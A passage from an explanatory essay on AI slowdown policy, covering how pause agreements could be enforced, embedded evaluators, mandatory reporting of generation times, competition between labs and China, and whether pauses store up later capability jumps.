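An agreement to slow down would be hard to enforce if its members could cheat in secret. Anthropic distinguishes detecting that someone has broken an agreement from verifying that everyone is keeping it, which is a higher standard. It considers even detection much harder than with other technologies. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and its inputs have many ordinary uses. Members would also have a reason to cheat, since whoever continued while the others paused could take the lead. They would also have to settle in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

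The main precedent Anthropic cites is the treaty that removed intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Governments took decades to build the inspection methods and trust behind such agreements, and the company doubts there is as much time for AI.

Embedded evaluators would help with companies that agree to admit them. An evaluator with an employee's access could check which models the researchers were using and when each training run had ended, so a breach of the waiting period would be much easier to establish than an excessive gain in capability. But thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have so far received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. The blogger also worries that a company could satisfy the wording of a risk assessment without making its models any safer.

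Ord proposes that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that computers can check. Regulators who knew only the more familiar doubling times could not tell how much a mandatory pause after each generation would slow each laboratory. Suppose that one laboratory doubles its models' capability with each six-month generation, while another gains 12 per cent with each one-month generation, so that both double every six months. If all improvement stopped for 60 days after every generation, the first would need eight months to double and the second eighteen.

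Companies could start reporting generation times without agreeing on what intelligence is, and falling times would be a warning that people could check. Reporting would not settle whether an explosion had begun, though. Measurements are too rough to show which side of the threshold a self-improvement loop is on, so a sensible regulator would set limits well below the estimated threshold.

### Would rivals simply continue?

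The usual objection to any slowdown is that competitors will not join it. Each laboratory might prefer that everyone slow down, yet still gain by continuing, regardless of what the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it makes a voluntary limit fragile. A law that applied to every American company would remove part of the problem, which is one reason Amodei wants legislation. OpenAI has called for common standards so that companies that take more time over safety do not lose out.

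An American law would not bind China. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would combine domestic limits with tighter restrictions on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. thezvi thinks this objection is weaker than Amodei supposes because America's lead is large. A 60-day delay would use up about a sixth of a one-year lead but more than all of a one-month lead. If self-improvement accelerated, a lead of the same number of months would mean a much larger lead in capability, so each week of delay would be harder to accept.

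Gains also spread between laboratories, so a rule that measured each company separately could miss the network-wide acceleration that Burtsev describes. Similarly, if Anthropic released a new model on the first day of its own wait, a rival could use the model for research before Anthropic's staff did, unless the safeguards described earlier blocked the request. A legal waiting period should therefore apply to anyone's use of the model for capability research.

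The spread of ideas also helps a slowdown. If the leading company publishes less and releases its models later, the companies behind it have less to copy, so they slow down somewhat too. The size of this effect depends on how much they were learning from the leader.

### Does a pause store up a later jump?

While a company delays a training run, its researchers can keep finding better methods and its suppliers can keep delivering chips. UA.News reports that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, and that Amodei acknowledges this will make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it. If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, a run that started six weeks late would use methods about 14 per cent more efficient. After a full year, if the stock of chips also tripled, developers could begin a run with nine times the effective compute of the one they postponed.

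The danger of a pause of this kind is that the world would go from one model to a much stronger one without seeing anything in between, though capability would not usually end up higher than it would have anyway. Ord already considers such large jumps between releases a risk of self-improvement. A waiting period could have the same effect if companies saved up many small improvements for one big model so that they had to wait only once.

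The remedy is to limit the size of the steps as well as their timing. After a pause, developers could raise training compute in stages and test each model before training the next. Alaga and Schuett similarly propose that developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. Under such a rule, companies would still have the chips and ideas that had accumulated during the pause, but they could not use all of them at once.
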